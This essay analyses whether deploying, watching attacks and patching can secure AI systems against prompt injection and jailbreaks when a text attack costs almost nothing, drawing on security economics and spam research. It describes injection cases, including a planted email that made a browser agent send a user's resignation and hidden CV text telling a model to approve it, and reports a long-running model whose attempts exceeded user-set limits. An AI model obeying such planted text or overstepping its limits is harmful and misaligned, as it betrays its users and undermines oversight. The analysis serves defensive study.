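# Whether deploying, observing attacks and patching makes AI systems secure when an attack costs almost nothing

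## The argument for learning by deployment, and attacks made of text

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing an AI system before anyone knows everything that can go wrong with it, watching how people use and abuse it, correcting what fails, and releasing it again. AI developers defend the practice as a way to make systems safe. Some also defend it as a way to make them secure, meaning protected against people who try to make them misbehave. That second claim is hardest to defend when an attack consists only of text, such as a sentence in an email, a comment on a web page or a request in a chat window. Sending such text costs almost nothing, even if an attacker has to try again after a failure.

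### The deploy-and-patch loop

In a typical deploy-and-patch loop, a developer tests a system as well as it can and releases it, often to a small group first. The developer then learns of failures and attacks from logs, automated monitors, users and outside researchers. It retrains the model, updates a filter or restricts what the system may do. It also adds the failure to its tests and releases the new version. Attackers then try new attacks on it, and the cycle repeats.

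OpenAI has made the case for deploying, observing attacks and patching most fully. An early version, *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), draws on two years of selling access to GPT-3 and other models. The company had prepared mainly for political disinformation and malicious code, but it went on to stop hundreds of actors who were misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products. Its fear of disinformation had also led it to cap the length of the model's output, on the assumption that this would hinder long misleading articles. Use of the model corrected that assumption when a pilot study showed that the cap had little effect on violations of the rules.

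OpenAI sets out the general principle in *How we think about safety and alignment*. The company once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in a single leap. On that view, it made sense to treat existing systems with more caution than their power seemed to warrant, and in 2019 OpenAI at first withheld its language model GPT-2. It now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. In such a world, the company writes, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), called the worry about GPT-2 misplaced in retrospect and iterative deployment "one of the most important things we've figured out", but added that it is not the company's only safety strategy.

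OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) applies the principle to security. Atlas is a web browser with a built-in agent, a language model that can click, type and act on the user's behalf. OpenAI cites what it calls a familiar lesson from security, that protection comes from testing real systems under pressure, reacting to failures and shipping fixes. Some of this testing happens inside the company, where an AI attacker looks for weaknesses before outsiders find them. OpenAI thinks prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully "solved", so it aims to reduce the risk in practice by continuing to raise the cost of exploitation. It is fairer to judge the approach against that aim than against invulnerability.

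It is somewhat at odds with the company's stated goal of having people trust the agent with their browser as they would trust a competent, security-aware colleague or friend. The software developer Simon Willison objected that a friend who abuses such trust faces social consequences, whereas no one can hold an AI system to account.

### A failure that the tests had missed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published in July, describes a case that the company takes as support for the loop. It involved a model built to work on its own for very long periods, which had recently disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős. Employees were using the model under monitoring. Earlier models had stopped when they met an obstacle, but this one often kept trying, and some of its attempts went beyond the limits its users had set. OpenAI's earlier tests had not caught this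 behaviour.

OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model to retain its instructions over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can halt it. Engineers then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed low in severity. It then restored limited access, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

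This is convincing evidence that use reveals what tests miss, but weaker evidence that the repairs hold, because it includes only a small replay and a few weeks of observation. The following month, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported a two-week pause in part of the company's training. By then OpenAI had had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and had seen early signs that a coming model might have critical hacking ability. OpenAI wrote that it needed a broader approach than its existing safety framework. By November, its cycle of deploying, observing and patching included safety reviews. A model and its safeguards had to pass one review before moving from research to use by employees and another before public release, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*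 (2026).

The July case also had favourable conditions, since the users were a small number of employees and the company could switch the model off. In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the blogger thezvi distinguishes this sort of closed iterative deployment from the open kind, and argues that a developer can be much bolder with the closed kind because it has better options when something goes wrong. A browser that the public uses to read the open web is much closer to the open kind. Thezvi also argues that iterative deployment is a good policy only if the developer also uses it to find out when to stop.

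### Accidents and attackers

Another difference between the long-running model and a browser under attack matters more for security, which is that attackers change their methods in response to a fix. The model did look for ways round obstacles during a task, but its failure was an accident, and nobody redesigned it afterwards to get past the new safeguards.

This affects what a developer can learn from its own records. Suppose a fault causes a hundred failures a month, then five in the month after a repair. Five is a reasonable forecast for next month if the failures were accidents and people keep using the system as before. If they were attacks, five may only be the number of attackers who have not yet noticed the repair.

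OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes how attacks on agents changed. Early attacks could be as crude as a direct command edited into a Wikipedia article. As models became less vulnerable to these, attackers turned to social engineering, which manipulates a target through a plausible pretext. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 was written as a routine office email about a restructuring. In testing, it worked half the time when the user made one particular request. OpenAI adds that filters meant to separate malicious text from ordinary text usually miss attacks this well developed, because detecting them means detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

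This history arguably supports deploying, observing attacks and patching, because the crude attacks became much less effective and attackers had to think harder. But the email cost no more to send than the crude command.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Text attacks on language models come in two main kinds, and they differ in who the attacker is.

A *prompt injection* is text that an attacker places in material an AI system reads, such as a web page or an email, to make the system act for the attacker instead of its user. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) gives a mild example. A user asks an agent to compare apartments, and one listing contains instructions for AI systems to recommend it whatever the user wants, which could lead the user to view a worse apartment.

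A *jailbreak* is a prompt with which a user gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, if a developer has trained a chatbot never to write insults, a user who words a request so that the chatbot writes an insulting limerick has jailbroken it. Some jailbreaks are also prompt injections. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) counts a jailbreak as an injection when the user's text is written to look as if it comes from a source with more authority.

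A developer trying to learn from attacks may hear about a prompt injection from the user, who is usually the victim and may notice it. A person who has jailbroken a chatbot got what they wanted and has no reason to report it.

Both attacks work because a language model has no firm boundary between instructions and data. The model takes a stretch of text, predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), adds it to the text and repeats. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) writes this computation as *F*(*p* ‖ *d*), where *F* is the model, *p* is the developer's prompt, *d* is the outside material, and ‖ means that the application joins *p* and *d* end to end. Nothing prevents the outside material from containing instructions of its own.

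In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C imagines a hiring tool that instructs a model to score CVs against a job's requirements. One candidate's CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it. The tool's builder regards the CV as data, but the model processes it as more text from which to predict the next token. Databases once had a similar weakness, SQL injection, but engineers could make database software keep commands and data apart.

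Developers label the user's words and the contents of web pages within a prompt, and train models to give weight to those labels. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering practice but not a hard security boundary. The model has to recognise which part of the text is which and then act on the distinction. It can fail at either step, though training makes failure rarer. David C therefore prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a component that an outsider can talk into misusing its privileges. He thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fix this vulnerability completely.

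### What an attack costs

Only part of an attack costs almost nothing. Attack cost is the total cost of finding an attack, sending it, being caught, and turning success into gain.

Attacks made of text cost almost nothing to send. *Fake News, Real Crashes* (2026) examines a close relative of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants a false news report to target AI agents that trade on a news feed. Writing the report costs less than a cent and posting it costs a negligible amount, however many agents read the feed. The estimated profit from trading ahead of them is about $10 per agent, so the attack is hardly worth the trouble with one agent, but with a thousand the same post would bring in $10,000. The profit is an estimate because the experiment measured only the trades that the false reports forced in a simulation, about $16,000 worth per agent each time.

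Finding an attack costs more than using one, and defenders can raise that cost. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would spend to find a reusable jailbreak, one that works on at least a set share of the requests in some harmful domain. It is easy to find a jailbreak that works once, but establishing that it works reliably is expensive because the attacker pays for every trial. For prompt injection, *SecPO* (2026) tested a form of adversarial training, in which a model is trained on attacks so that it learns to resist them. The mean cost of a successful attack rose from $5.92 to $34.90, and the mean number of queries to the target rose from 109 to 227. Those averages cover only successful attacks, so they leave out what an attacker would spend on failures.

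Making an attack text nearly six times as expensive to find is a real gain for the defender. But the attacker pays to find the text only once and can then send it many times. If the $34.90 text went to 10,000 targets, finding it would have cost about a third of a cent per target. The defender's gain therefore depends largely on whether one text works against many systems, and for how long.

The consequences of being caught vary widely. David C points out that attackers will probably have to refine their attacks, and that failed attempts to use a system's tools can expose them early. OpenAI says its monitors can catch people testing injections on its platform before they use them elsewhere. But an attacker who practises on a model running on private hardware gives no such warning, and one who posts an attack anonymously loses little if someone takes the post down.

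Using text helps an attacker least with making money from the attack. In one demonstration, OpenAI's automated attacker planted an email that led the Atlas agent, when asked for an out-of-office reply, to send the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. That would be a disaster for the user, but it is hard to see how a thief would make money from it. A thief who steals bank details still has to sell them or find a way to move the money, and either step can fail or leave a trail. In November 2025 OpenAI said that it had not yet seen attackers adopt prompt injection to any significant degree, though it expected them to invest in it. The difficulty of making money from these attacks may be part of the reason. Agents may also have been too few to be worth attacking, or some attacks may have gone unseen.

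### Five premises and a standard

For the loop to make a system secure against attackers, five things have to be true.

1. **Visibility:** the developer notices the attacks.
2. **Generalisation:** a fix stops more than the one attack that prompted it.
3. **Progress:** fixes raise attackers' costs faster than attackers adapt.
4. **Speed:** fixes arrive before attackers have done much harm.
5. **Tolerable loss:** the harm that people suffer while the developer learns is bearable.

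Attacks that are easy to write most obviously make generalisation and progress harder. An attacker whose message has stopped working can reword it, and David C warns against filters that block known phrases because there are endless ways to rephrase an attack. Defenders also have to patch faster, since a text that works can reach many targets on the day someone finds it.

"Secure" also needs a definition, since OpenAI itself does not promise to stop every attack. A workable definition has two conditions. First, the expected yearly loss from attacks must be smaller than the yearly benefit of using the system, or *n* × *s* × *L* < *B*, where *n* is the number of attacks the system faces in a year, *s* is the share that succeed, *L* is the average loss from a successful attack and *B* is the yearly benefit. Second, no single successful attack can cause a loss greater than a fixed amount *C*.

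A hypothetical email assistant is worth $600 a year to its user. It receives 200 malicious emails a year, 1% of them succeed, and each success costs $100 on average. The expected loss is $200 a year, so the assistant is worth using. If attackers, who can send emails for free, send ten times as many, the expected loss rises to $2,000 and the assistant is no longer worth using, even though the model is just as hard to fool as before. A falling success rate therefore doesn't prove that security is improving if the number of attempts can grow faster than the rate falls.

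The ceiling is needed because a low average loss can include rare, very large losses. Suppose that one in 10,000 successful attacks empties a savings account of $80,000. This adds only $8 to the average loss, and at the original volume of email the assistant still passes the first condition easily, but few people would accept an assistant with that risk. OpenAI acknowledges that a model's risks may one day become unacceptable even relative to its benefits, and mentions tighter environments and trusted users as possible responses. David C goes further and says that a language model may be the wrong tool where a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk. He treats the worst case as whatever would happen if the attacker could use the system's tools directly. A developer can work that out before release from the list of tools alone, without having seen an attack.

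## Theory: what models of flaw finding and attackers' incentives predict

Developers and attackers search the same system for flaws, developers to fix them and attackers to use them. Deploying a system, observing attacks and patching it therefore works best if the developer usually finds the flaws first. Researchers had modelled this competition for ordinary software long before language models existed. Others have modelled when attackers have enough incentive to look for flaws.

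### A defender who searches 10,000 times as hard

Ross Anderson, in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), imagined a large product, such as Windows 2000, with a million bugs, each of which shows up on average once per billion hours of testing. The attacker, Paddy, works for the Irish Republican Army and wants to break into a British Army computer, but he has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. The defender, Brian, has the source code, dozens of staff with PhDs and 10 million hours of testing a year.

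With a million bugs, one appears about every 1,000 hours of testing, so Paddy can expect to find one in his first year. Anderson writes that Brian will have found 100,000 by then, with a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. Both figures are ten times too high because they correspond to 100 million hours of testing rather than 10 million. Brian finds about 10,000 bugs, or 1% of the total, so he has about a 1% chance of having found Paddy's. This correction strengthens Anderson's point. Brian would need about 69 years of testing for an even chance of finding Paddy's bug.

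Paddy needs only one bug that Brian has missed. But the example depends on all the bugs being equally hard to find. If some are much easier than others, Paddy will tend to find the easy ones, which Brian has probably fixed already.

Anderson considered what might reduce the attacker's advantage. If only 1% of the bugs matter for security, the defender gains little, because Paddy can recruit 100 volunteers. A single change that removes many bugs helps more, as when a new compiler might remove every stack overflow (a common kind of memory error). A vendor could also make the security-critical part of the system small enough for testers to find all its bugs, but Anderson doubted that vendors would, because it would make applications harder to develop. Both remedies rely on changing the design rather than on finding bugs faster.

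### Testing time and the failure rate

Some real bugs show up far more often than others. *Murphy's law, the fitness of evolving species* (Brady, Anderson and Ball, 1999) works out how a large system with such bugs improves, assuming that testers run *t* random tests, trace every failure to its cause and fix it.

Suppose a bug makes a share *E* of tests fail until testers remove it. The chance that it survives *t* tests is exp(−*Et*), so its expected contribution to the failure rate after those tests is *E* × exp(−*Et*). This contribution is largest when *E* = 1/*t*, where it equals about 0.37/*t*. Testers have almost certainly removed any bug that shows up much more often than once in *t* tests, and a bug that shows up much less often adds little to the failure rate. A system that started with *N* bugs therefore has an expected failure rate of at most about 0.37*N*/*t*.

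That is only an upper limit. Brady and colleagues showed that a large system stays close to a curve of the same shape over a wide range of testing times:

failure rate ≈ *k*/*t*

Here *k* is a constant that depends on the initial quality of the code and the scope of the testing. The expected failure rate would fall exponentially with a single bug, but in a large system it halves only when total testing doubles. An engineer named Adams had already seen this pattern in the bug history of IBM's mainframe operating systems.

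For accidents, the *k*/*t* law is a good argument for deployment. If a developer's staff have tested a chatbot in 100,000 conversations and the public then holds a million a day, 100 days of public use would multiply the testing about a thousandfold. The failure rate would fall by about the same factor if the developer noticed and fixed every failure.

The argument is much weaker when applied to attackers, because the law describes failures on the kind of input the testers have been using. Brady and colleagues observe that when one team tests a program until it seems reliable and then hands it to another tester, important bugs often turn up quite quickly. Their "Murphy's law" is that debugging removes only as many bugs as it must for the program to pass the tests applied, so bugs outside the testers' focus remain. An attacker is a new tester who looks for inputs that ordinary users rarely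 try, and a hundred million conversations about recipes and homework may have tested those inputs very little.

Better tools for finding attacks do not necessarily change this balance. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (Anderson, 2002) showed that if bugs become easier for everyone to find from the start, defenders remove more of them but attackers find the remaining ones faster, so the failure rate for a given amount of testing stays the same. If this carries over to language models, an automated attacker like OpenAI's gives the developer an advantage only while it is better than the attackers' own tools, or while the developer can use it first.

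### Whether the supply of flaws runs down

The *k*/*t* law also assumes that nobody adds new flaws. If a system has 1,000 flaws and its developer removes half of the remaining ones every year, about one is left after ten years. But if updates and new features also add 100 flaws a year, the number settles at about 200.

It is hard to say which case text attacks resemble, because the answer depends on what counts as a flaw. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts of 100 tokens, and no developer could block the harmful ones individually. But if the harmful texts all exploit the same dozen weaknesses, a dozen good fixes might be enough. Whether the loop works depends on how many texts each fix stops (the premise of generalisation), so the number of attack texts is a poor guide.

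For ordinary software, Eric Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), asked whether finding and fixing flaws pays at all if the supply is not running down. Suppose that a well-meaning researcher discovers a flaw that nobody is exploiting. Publishing it together with a fix also tells attackers about it, and because many users are slow to install fixes, some will suffer break-ins, at a total cost of *C*pub. If the researcher keeps quiet, nothing happens unless an attacker finds the same flaw independently, which has probability *p*r. In that case there is a period of secret exploitation, which costs *C*priv, and then the public phase as well. Publishing reduces the expected cost only if

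*p*r × (*C*priv + *C*pub) > *C*pub

If the secret phase would cost $1 million and the public phase $4 million, publishing reduces expected losses only if attackers had a better than 80% chance of finding the flaw themselves. When the supply of flaws is effectively endless, that chance is close to zero, so publishing does more harm than good.

Rescorla also considered a supply of flaws that shrinks slowly, so that attackers eventually find every one. Publishing a flaw then mostly brings forward a cost that users would have borne later. If a cost next year counts for 3% less than the same cost today, publishing is worthwhile only if discovery by attackers costs users about 12% more than discovery by a researcher. If it counts for 12% less, the difference has to be about 52%. Rescorla thought such large differences unlikely. His data could not rule out a constant supply, but later figures for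 the operating system OpenBSD do show some depletion, according to *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting* (Ozment, 2005).

Most of this pessimism does not carry over to a chatbot or agent that runs on its developer's own servers. The developer can change the system for every user at once without announcing what was wrong, so *C*pub may be small. Rescorla says in a footnote that finding and fixing flaws may be worthwhile if they can be fixed without disclosure. The loop also deals mostly with attacks that are already happening, and he notes that disclosure has an immediate benefit in such cases. Birger Toedtmann, replying to Rescorla on a mailing list, objected that the argument leaves out the damage from automated, large-scale attacks. That objection is stronger for text attacks, since one person with a working text could do a lot of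 harm in the secret phase.

The question about the supply of flaws still applies, because even a cheap, quick and private fix can leave attackers with as many other ways in as before.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

A developer can use a log of past attacks to estimate the chance that the next attack will use a technique not in the log. The method comes from Alan Turing and the statistician I. J. Good, who published it in 1953. The estimate is the number of techniques that appear exactly once in the log, divided by the total number of attacks. If 1,000 logged attacks include 50 that each used a technique seen only once, the chance that the next attack will use a new technique is about 5%.

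This works because each attack in the log can be treated as if it came after the other 999. For 50 of the 1,000 attacks, the technique appears in none of the others, so it would have been new to someone who had seen only those. The next attack should use a new technique about equally often, or about 5% of the time.

The Good-Turing estimate lets a developer learn something useful about an incomplete catalogue without guessing how many techniques exist. But it assumes that the next attacks come from the same source as the previous ones, with each technique as popular as before. An adaptive attacker breaks this assumption. Once the developer has blocked the known techniques, people who used them have a reason to switch, and most of the attacks that succeed next month may be of kinds that made up 5% of attempts this month. The log also contains only attacks that somebody noticed, so the 5% leaves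 out any technique that works so well that victims never find out.

### Limits on filters

A developer might hope to avoid repeated patching with a filter that recognises harmful text in general. Two theoretical results bear on how good such a filter can be.

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) concluded that filtering a model's outputs by their meaning is, in general, an undecidable problem. Their reason was that a capable model can write programs and follow instructions for transforming text, and a classical theorem of computer science shows that no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do. They also argued that a user could assemble a forbidden answer from several permitted ones, so even a perfect check of each output would not be enough.

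A problem is undecidable if no procedure gets every case right. A filter could still be right 99.9% of the time, or it could block anything it can't classify, which would annoy some legitimate users. The undecidability result also doesn't apply to a system that can only choose from a short list of fixed replies.

Sarah Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, addressed the more practical case of a filter with limited computing power. They proved that there are language models for which no efficient filter can tell certain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that filtering outputs is also intractable in some settings. The proofs assume, as is standard in cryptography, that particular problems take a long time to solve. The result for prompts also requires the filter to be weaker than the model, so that the model can work out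 what a disguised prompt means and the filter cannot. This condition is realistic, because developers usually want filters that are much cheaper to run than the model. But the theorem shows only that such models and prompts exist, not how often real attackers would exploit the gap.

Both results apply more naturally to jailbreaks than to prompt injections. In a jailbreak, the harm comes from what the text means to a user who wants it. Attackers often use an injection to trigger an action, such as sending an email to a stranger, and software can block that action or ask the user about it without understanding the text that led to it.

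### When an attack pays

A filter that misses one attack in a thousand may still be good enough to make attacking a waste of money. An attacker who wants a profit needs *p* × *g* > *c*, where *p* is the success rate per attempt, *g* is the gain from a success and *c* is the cost of an attempt. The break-even rate is therefore

*p** = *c*/*g*

Suppose an attempt costs one cent and a success brings in $50. The attack pays if more than 0.02% of attempts succeed, or one in 5,000. Now suppose each attempt requires an account, and the platform catches half the attempts. Each time it catches one, it closes the account, which costs the attacker $5. Sending the text still costs one cent, but the average cost of an attempt rises to $2.51. The attack then pays only if more than about 5% of attempts succeed, which is about 250 times the earlier rate.

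An attacker who posts a text anonymously has no account to lose, so in that case the break-even rate stays near 0.02%.

An attacker who wants to get into one particular system is less interested in the average than in the chance of succeeding at least once. If every attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, that chance after *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, and a 95% chance in 300. If the developer cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance. Those attempts cost $30 at one cent each, which would deter almost nobody, and about $7,500 at $2.51 each. A tenfold reduction in the success rate therefore adds very little security when attempts are free, but a good deal more when they are expensive.

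This calculation assumes that each attempt succeeds or fails independently. If a text fails because the system always rejects it, sending it 3,000 times achieves nothing. A published success rate of 1% could mean that each attempt has a 1% chance of working on any target, or that every attempt works on one target in 100 and none works on the others. A persistent attacker would get into nearly all the targets in the first case and only 1% of them in the second. An attacker who sends one message to each of a million targets would get into about 1% of them in either case.

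The formulas also require estimates of *p* and *g*. Developers can measure *p* in tests, but it may change as soon as attackers start to adapt, and only attackers know much about *g*.

### Layers, and attackers who learn

Repeated attempts look much less threatening if an attack has to get past several defences. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, analysed *m* layers that each let an attack through with probability *q*. If the layers fail independently, the chance that at least one of *n* attacks gets past all of them is

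1 − (1 − *q*ᵐ)ⁿ

If six layers each fail 10% of the time, one attack in a million gets through, and 1,000 attacks have only a 0.1% chance of producing a success. With a million attacks, three more layers bring the chance back to 0.1%. A few extra layers can make up for a thousandfold increase in attacks, which is the most encouraging result for defenders in this literature.

The benefit of adding layers again depends mostly on the layers failing independently. If several of them are language models that read the same email, a message that looks like routine office business may fool them all for the same reason. Suppose that 1% of attack texts fool every such layer. Then at least 1% of attacks will get through them, however many the developer adds.

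Lohn also considered attackers who learn. Once such an attacker finds a way past a layer, that layer stays broken, so the attacker can break the layers one at a time. The average number of failed attempts before all of them are broken is *m*(1 − *q*)/*q*. For the same six layers, this is 54, while an attacker who could not learn would need about a million attempts.

Detection protects the defender in this model. Every failed attempt gives the defender a chance to catch the attacker, find out which layers are broken and repair them, much as in the deploy-and-patch loop. In one of Lohn's examples, a system has 15 layers, each layer takes about 20 attempts to break, and the defender detects 5% of attempts. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through undetected is then less than 5%. Doubling the detection rate reduces that chance to about one in 100 million.

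These figures assume that attackers don't share what they learn and that they have to practise where the defender can see them. Lohn expects attackers to be reluctant to share widely, because defenders might be listening. That seems reasonable for valuable secrets but less so for jailbreaks, which people may share for fun. Attackers can also practise on a private copy of a similar model, where the detection rate is zero. A repair made after one attack may also stop other attackers who had found the same weakness, an advantage for defenders that Lohn leaves out. In this model, the loop works well when the defender can see attackers learning and badly when they learn elsewhere, so keeping good records is not enough to give the defender visibility.

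### Why cheap attacks can still be rare

Herley's *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* examines why attackers haven't emptied everyone's bank account if sending an attack costs almost nothing and the break-even rate can be as low as 0.02%. He argued that if attacks had no cost, criminals would attack every target all the time, and spam would overwhelm all other traffic. So the cost can't be zero, and it has to include the search for suitable victims. The gain has to be averaged over all attempts, including failures.

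Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), applied the same reasoning to people who are careless about security and usually come to no harm. Their example is a bank account that opens for anyone who knows the name of the owner's dog. The attack looks trivial against one known victim, but most people's accounts do not open that way, and learning the names of a million people's dogs would cost far more than the information is worth. Many weaknesses survive for years because nobody can exploit them at a profit, even though there are many profitable victims.

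Those victims are hard to tell apart from everyone else. Herley calculated that if one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find a visible sign about 500 times as common among suitable victims as among the rest.

An attacker can avoid this problem by attacking everybody, but only if the attack costs next to nothing per person. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (Herley, 2010) compares the two approaches using a spam campaign that sent 350 million emails and brought in $2,800. That sum would pay for 386 hours of work at the minimum wage, so an attacker who spent an hour on each victim could reach 386 people. In one experiment, personal messages raised the success rate of phishing from 16% to 72%. But a success rate 4.5 times higher does not make up for reaching almost a million times fewer people. A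 targeted attacker therefore has to pick out unusually rich victims, and most people are not worth attacking individually.

Mass attacks also have drawbacks for the attacker. A message sent to millions is easy for defenders to notice, and it attracts imitators. *Small World*, a paper on collisions among attackers, shows that several attackers who go after the same victims collect less in total than one would alone. Stolen goods also lose value as the supply grows. For example, banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers, so a thief with stolen bank passwords needs someone to receive the money and send it on irreversibly. Such helpers are scarcer than passwords.

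Language models weaken this protection. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, argue that attackers used to have to choose between reaching many people and tailoring the attack to each one, because tailoring took human labour. A model can read each victim's files and work out what that person would pay to protect. In one test on the archived emails of the energy company Enron, a language model found more than 600 passwords, about twice as many as a conventional tool, with fewer false alarms. It cost $60 to $100, compared with $1.50 for the conventional tool, but Carlini and colleagues expected the price to keep falling. Errors also do little harm to such an attack, which loses about 10% of its value if the model goes wrong in 10% of attempts.

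Agents may weaken Herley's argument further. If an attacker takes control of an agent that can already read its user's email and make payments, the agent could do much of the work of finding valuable material and moving money. Herley's argument explains why an attack can be possible and still rare, but the attack may not stay rare when this work becomes easier. The argument also applies only to attackers who want money. Spies, vandals and people with a grudge may be willing to attack at a loss.

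A quiet year may mean that a developer's defences are working, or that attackers have not yet found a way to make money. In the second case the developer has seen few attacks and learned little from them, and may have to start learning just when attacking becomes profitable.

### Rare successes and expected loss

Developers often report the share of attacks that succeed, because it is easy to measure. But if a few successful attacks cause most of the damage, this share can fall sharply without users becoming much safer, even when the number of attempts stays the same.

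Suppose a company's agents face 10,000 attempted attacks a year, of which 100 succeed. Ninety-nine of those cost the company $100 each and the other costs it $1 million, so the expected loss is $1,009,900. If the developer fixes the weaknesses behind 90 of the $100 losses, the success rate drops from 1% to 0.1%, but the expected loss drops by less than 1%, to $1,000,900.

The loop tends to produce this sort of progress because most reports and most material for new tests come from common attacks. If the company had instead capped the loss from any single attack at $1,000 and fixed nothing, 100 attacks would still have succeeded, but the expected loss would have been $10,900.

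Fixes can also change who keeps attacking. At $2.51 per attempt, an attacker who succeeds 1% of the time needs to gain $251 per success to break even. If a fix cuts the success rate to 0.1%, the attacker needs $2,510. Attackers after small sums then give up, while those after larger sums continue. Fewer people suffer small thefts, but the average loss per successful attack rises.

The number a developer most needs, and is least likely to have, is how often attacks succeed and cause very large losses. Even if attackers never changed their methods, 10,000 attempts without such a success would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000. If there were 10,000 attempts a year and each such success cost $1 million, a developer that had never seen one could still face an expected loss of up to about $3 million a year.

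## Spam: measured costs of attack and defence

Email spam is the longest-running test of the deploy-and-patch loop against text that costs almost nothing to send. For decades, mail providers have observed spam, changed their filters and watched spammers respond. Researchers have gained access to spammers' systems and measured success rates, revenues and prices, while AI developers mostly have to guess the equivalent figures for attacks on AI systems.

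### From 347.6 million addresses to 28 purchases

To measure how often spam leads to a sale, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, altered some of the spam sent by Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers that criminals control remotely). Storm's operators ran a few master servers, which passed instructions through intermediate machines, called proxies, to the thousands of infected computers that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own machines, which Storm then used as proxies. As instructions passed through these machines, the researchers replaced the links in the spam with links to websites they controlled. Nobody received more spam as a result, and anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the real site.

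The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The researchers' copy let visitors fill a shopping basket but showed an error message when they tried to check out, and the researchers counted each attempt as a sale. These are the results for 26 days in the spring of 2008:

| Stage | Number | Share of addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Addresses on the mailing lists | 347,590,389 | 100% |
| Messages that a mail server accepted | about 82.7 million | 23.8% |
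| Visits to the pharmacy | 10,522 | 1 in 33,000 |
| Attempted purchases | 28 | 1 in 12.4 million |

Kanich and colleagues added test accounts to the mailing lists to see how many messages got past spam filters. Of the pharmacy messages sent to their Gmail accounts, 0.00683% reached the inbox, or about one in 15,000. The figure was 0.00173% for Yahoo and zero for Hotmail. A commercial filter at the researchers' department let through 0.131%.

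These rates are hard to reconcile with the number of visits. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, fewer than 24,000 messages would have reached an inbox, and almost half of the recipients would have had to click to produce that many visits. Some people may have clicked on messages in their junk folders, but most visitors probably used mail systems with weaker filters. Kanich and colleagues found many small domains that seemed to have no effective protection. Storm could therefore stay in business despite excellent filters at the biggest providers, because its messages still reached people who used other providers.

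Two other campaigns tried to spread Storm by disguising it as software for viewing an electronic postcard. One person ran the researchers' harmless substitute for every 265,000 addresses in the first campaign, and one for every 178,000 in the second. These rates were about 47 and 70 times the rate of pharmacy purchases. If the program had been the real Storm, each success would have given the operators another computer.

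### Whether 28 sales paid for the spam

The 28 purchases came to $2,731.88, or nearly $100 each. Because their proxies handled only about 1.5% of Storm's network, Kanich and colleagues estimated that the whole campaign earned about $9,500 per active day, or $3.5 million a year if it ran every day. With so few sales, chance alone means the true average for a campaign of this size could be anywhere from about 19 to 40. Herley used this campaign to compare mass attacks with targeted ones.

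Whether these sales reached the break-even rate depends heavily on the price of sending. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) uses a price of $6 per million messages ($30 per 5 million) in one place and about $33 per million in another. Kanich and colleagues had used an anecdotal retail price of just under $80 per million. A spammer who advertises someone else's pharmacy typically earns a commission of 40% to 50%, while one who owns the pharmacy keeps all the revenue but has to pay for the pills.

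| Price per million messages | Cost of the campaign | Sales needed at 50% commission | Sales needed if the spammer keeps all revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | $2,086 | about 43 | about 21 |
| $33 | $11,470 | about 235 | about 118 |
| $80 | $27,807 | about 570 | about 285 |

Whether this campaign came close to breaking even depends on which of Rao and Reiley's two prices is used. A spammer on commission would have earned $1,366 from 28 sales, and so lost about $720 at $6 per million emails or about $10,100 at $33 per million. At the lower price, a spammer who owned the pharmacy would have had about $650 left to pay for drugs and web hosting.

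Storm kept sending pharmacy spam, so the campaign was presumably profitable. Kanich and colleagues suggest that Storm's operators ran it themselves and so paid no retail price for sending the messages. They note that it used nearly the same distribution of addresses as the campaigns that spread Storm, which only the operators had a reason to run. The main expense would then have been labour, which they guessed was equivalent to two or three good programmers. An extra million messages would have cost almost nothing, but the business would still have had to cover its wages.

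Filters probably made customers much more expensive to reach, though they didn't make messages more expensive to send. Rao and Reiley estimated that users would see about 300 times as much spam without filters. Sales would not have risen 300-fold, but they would only have had to rise about eightfold for spam on commission to be profitable at $33 per million messages.

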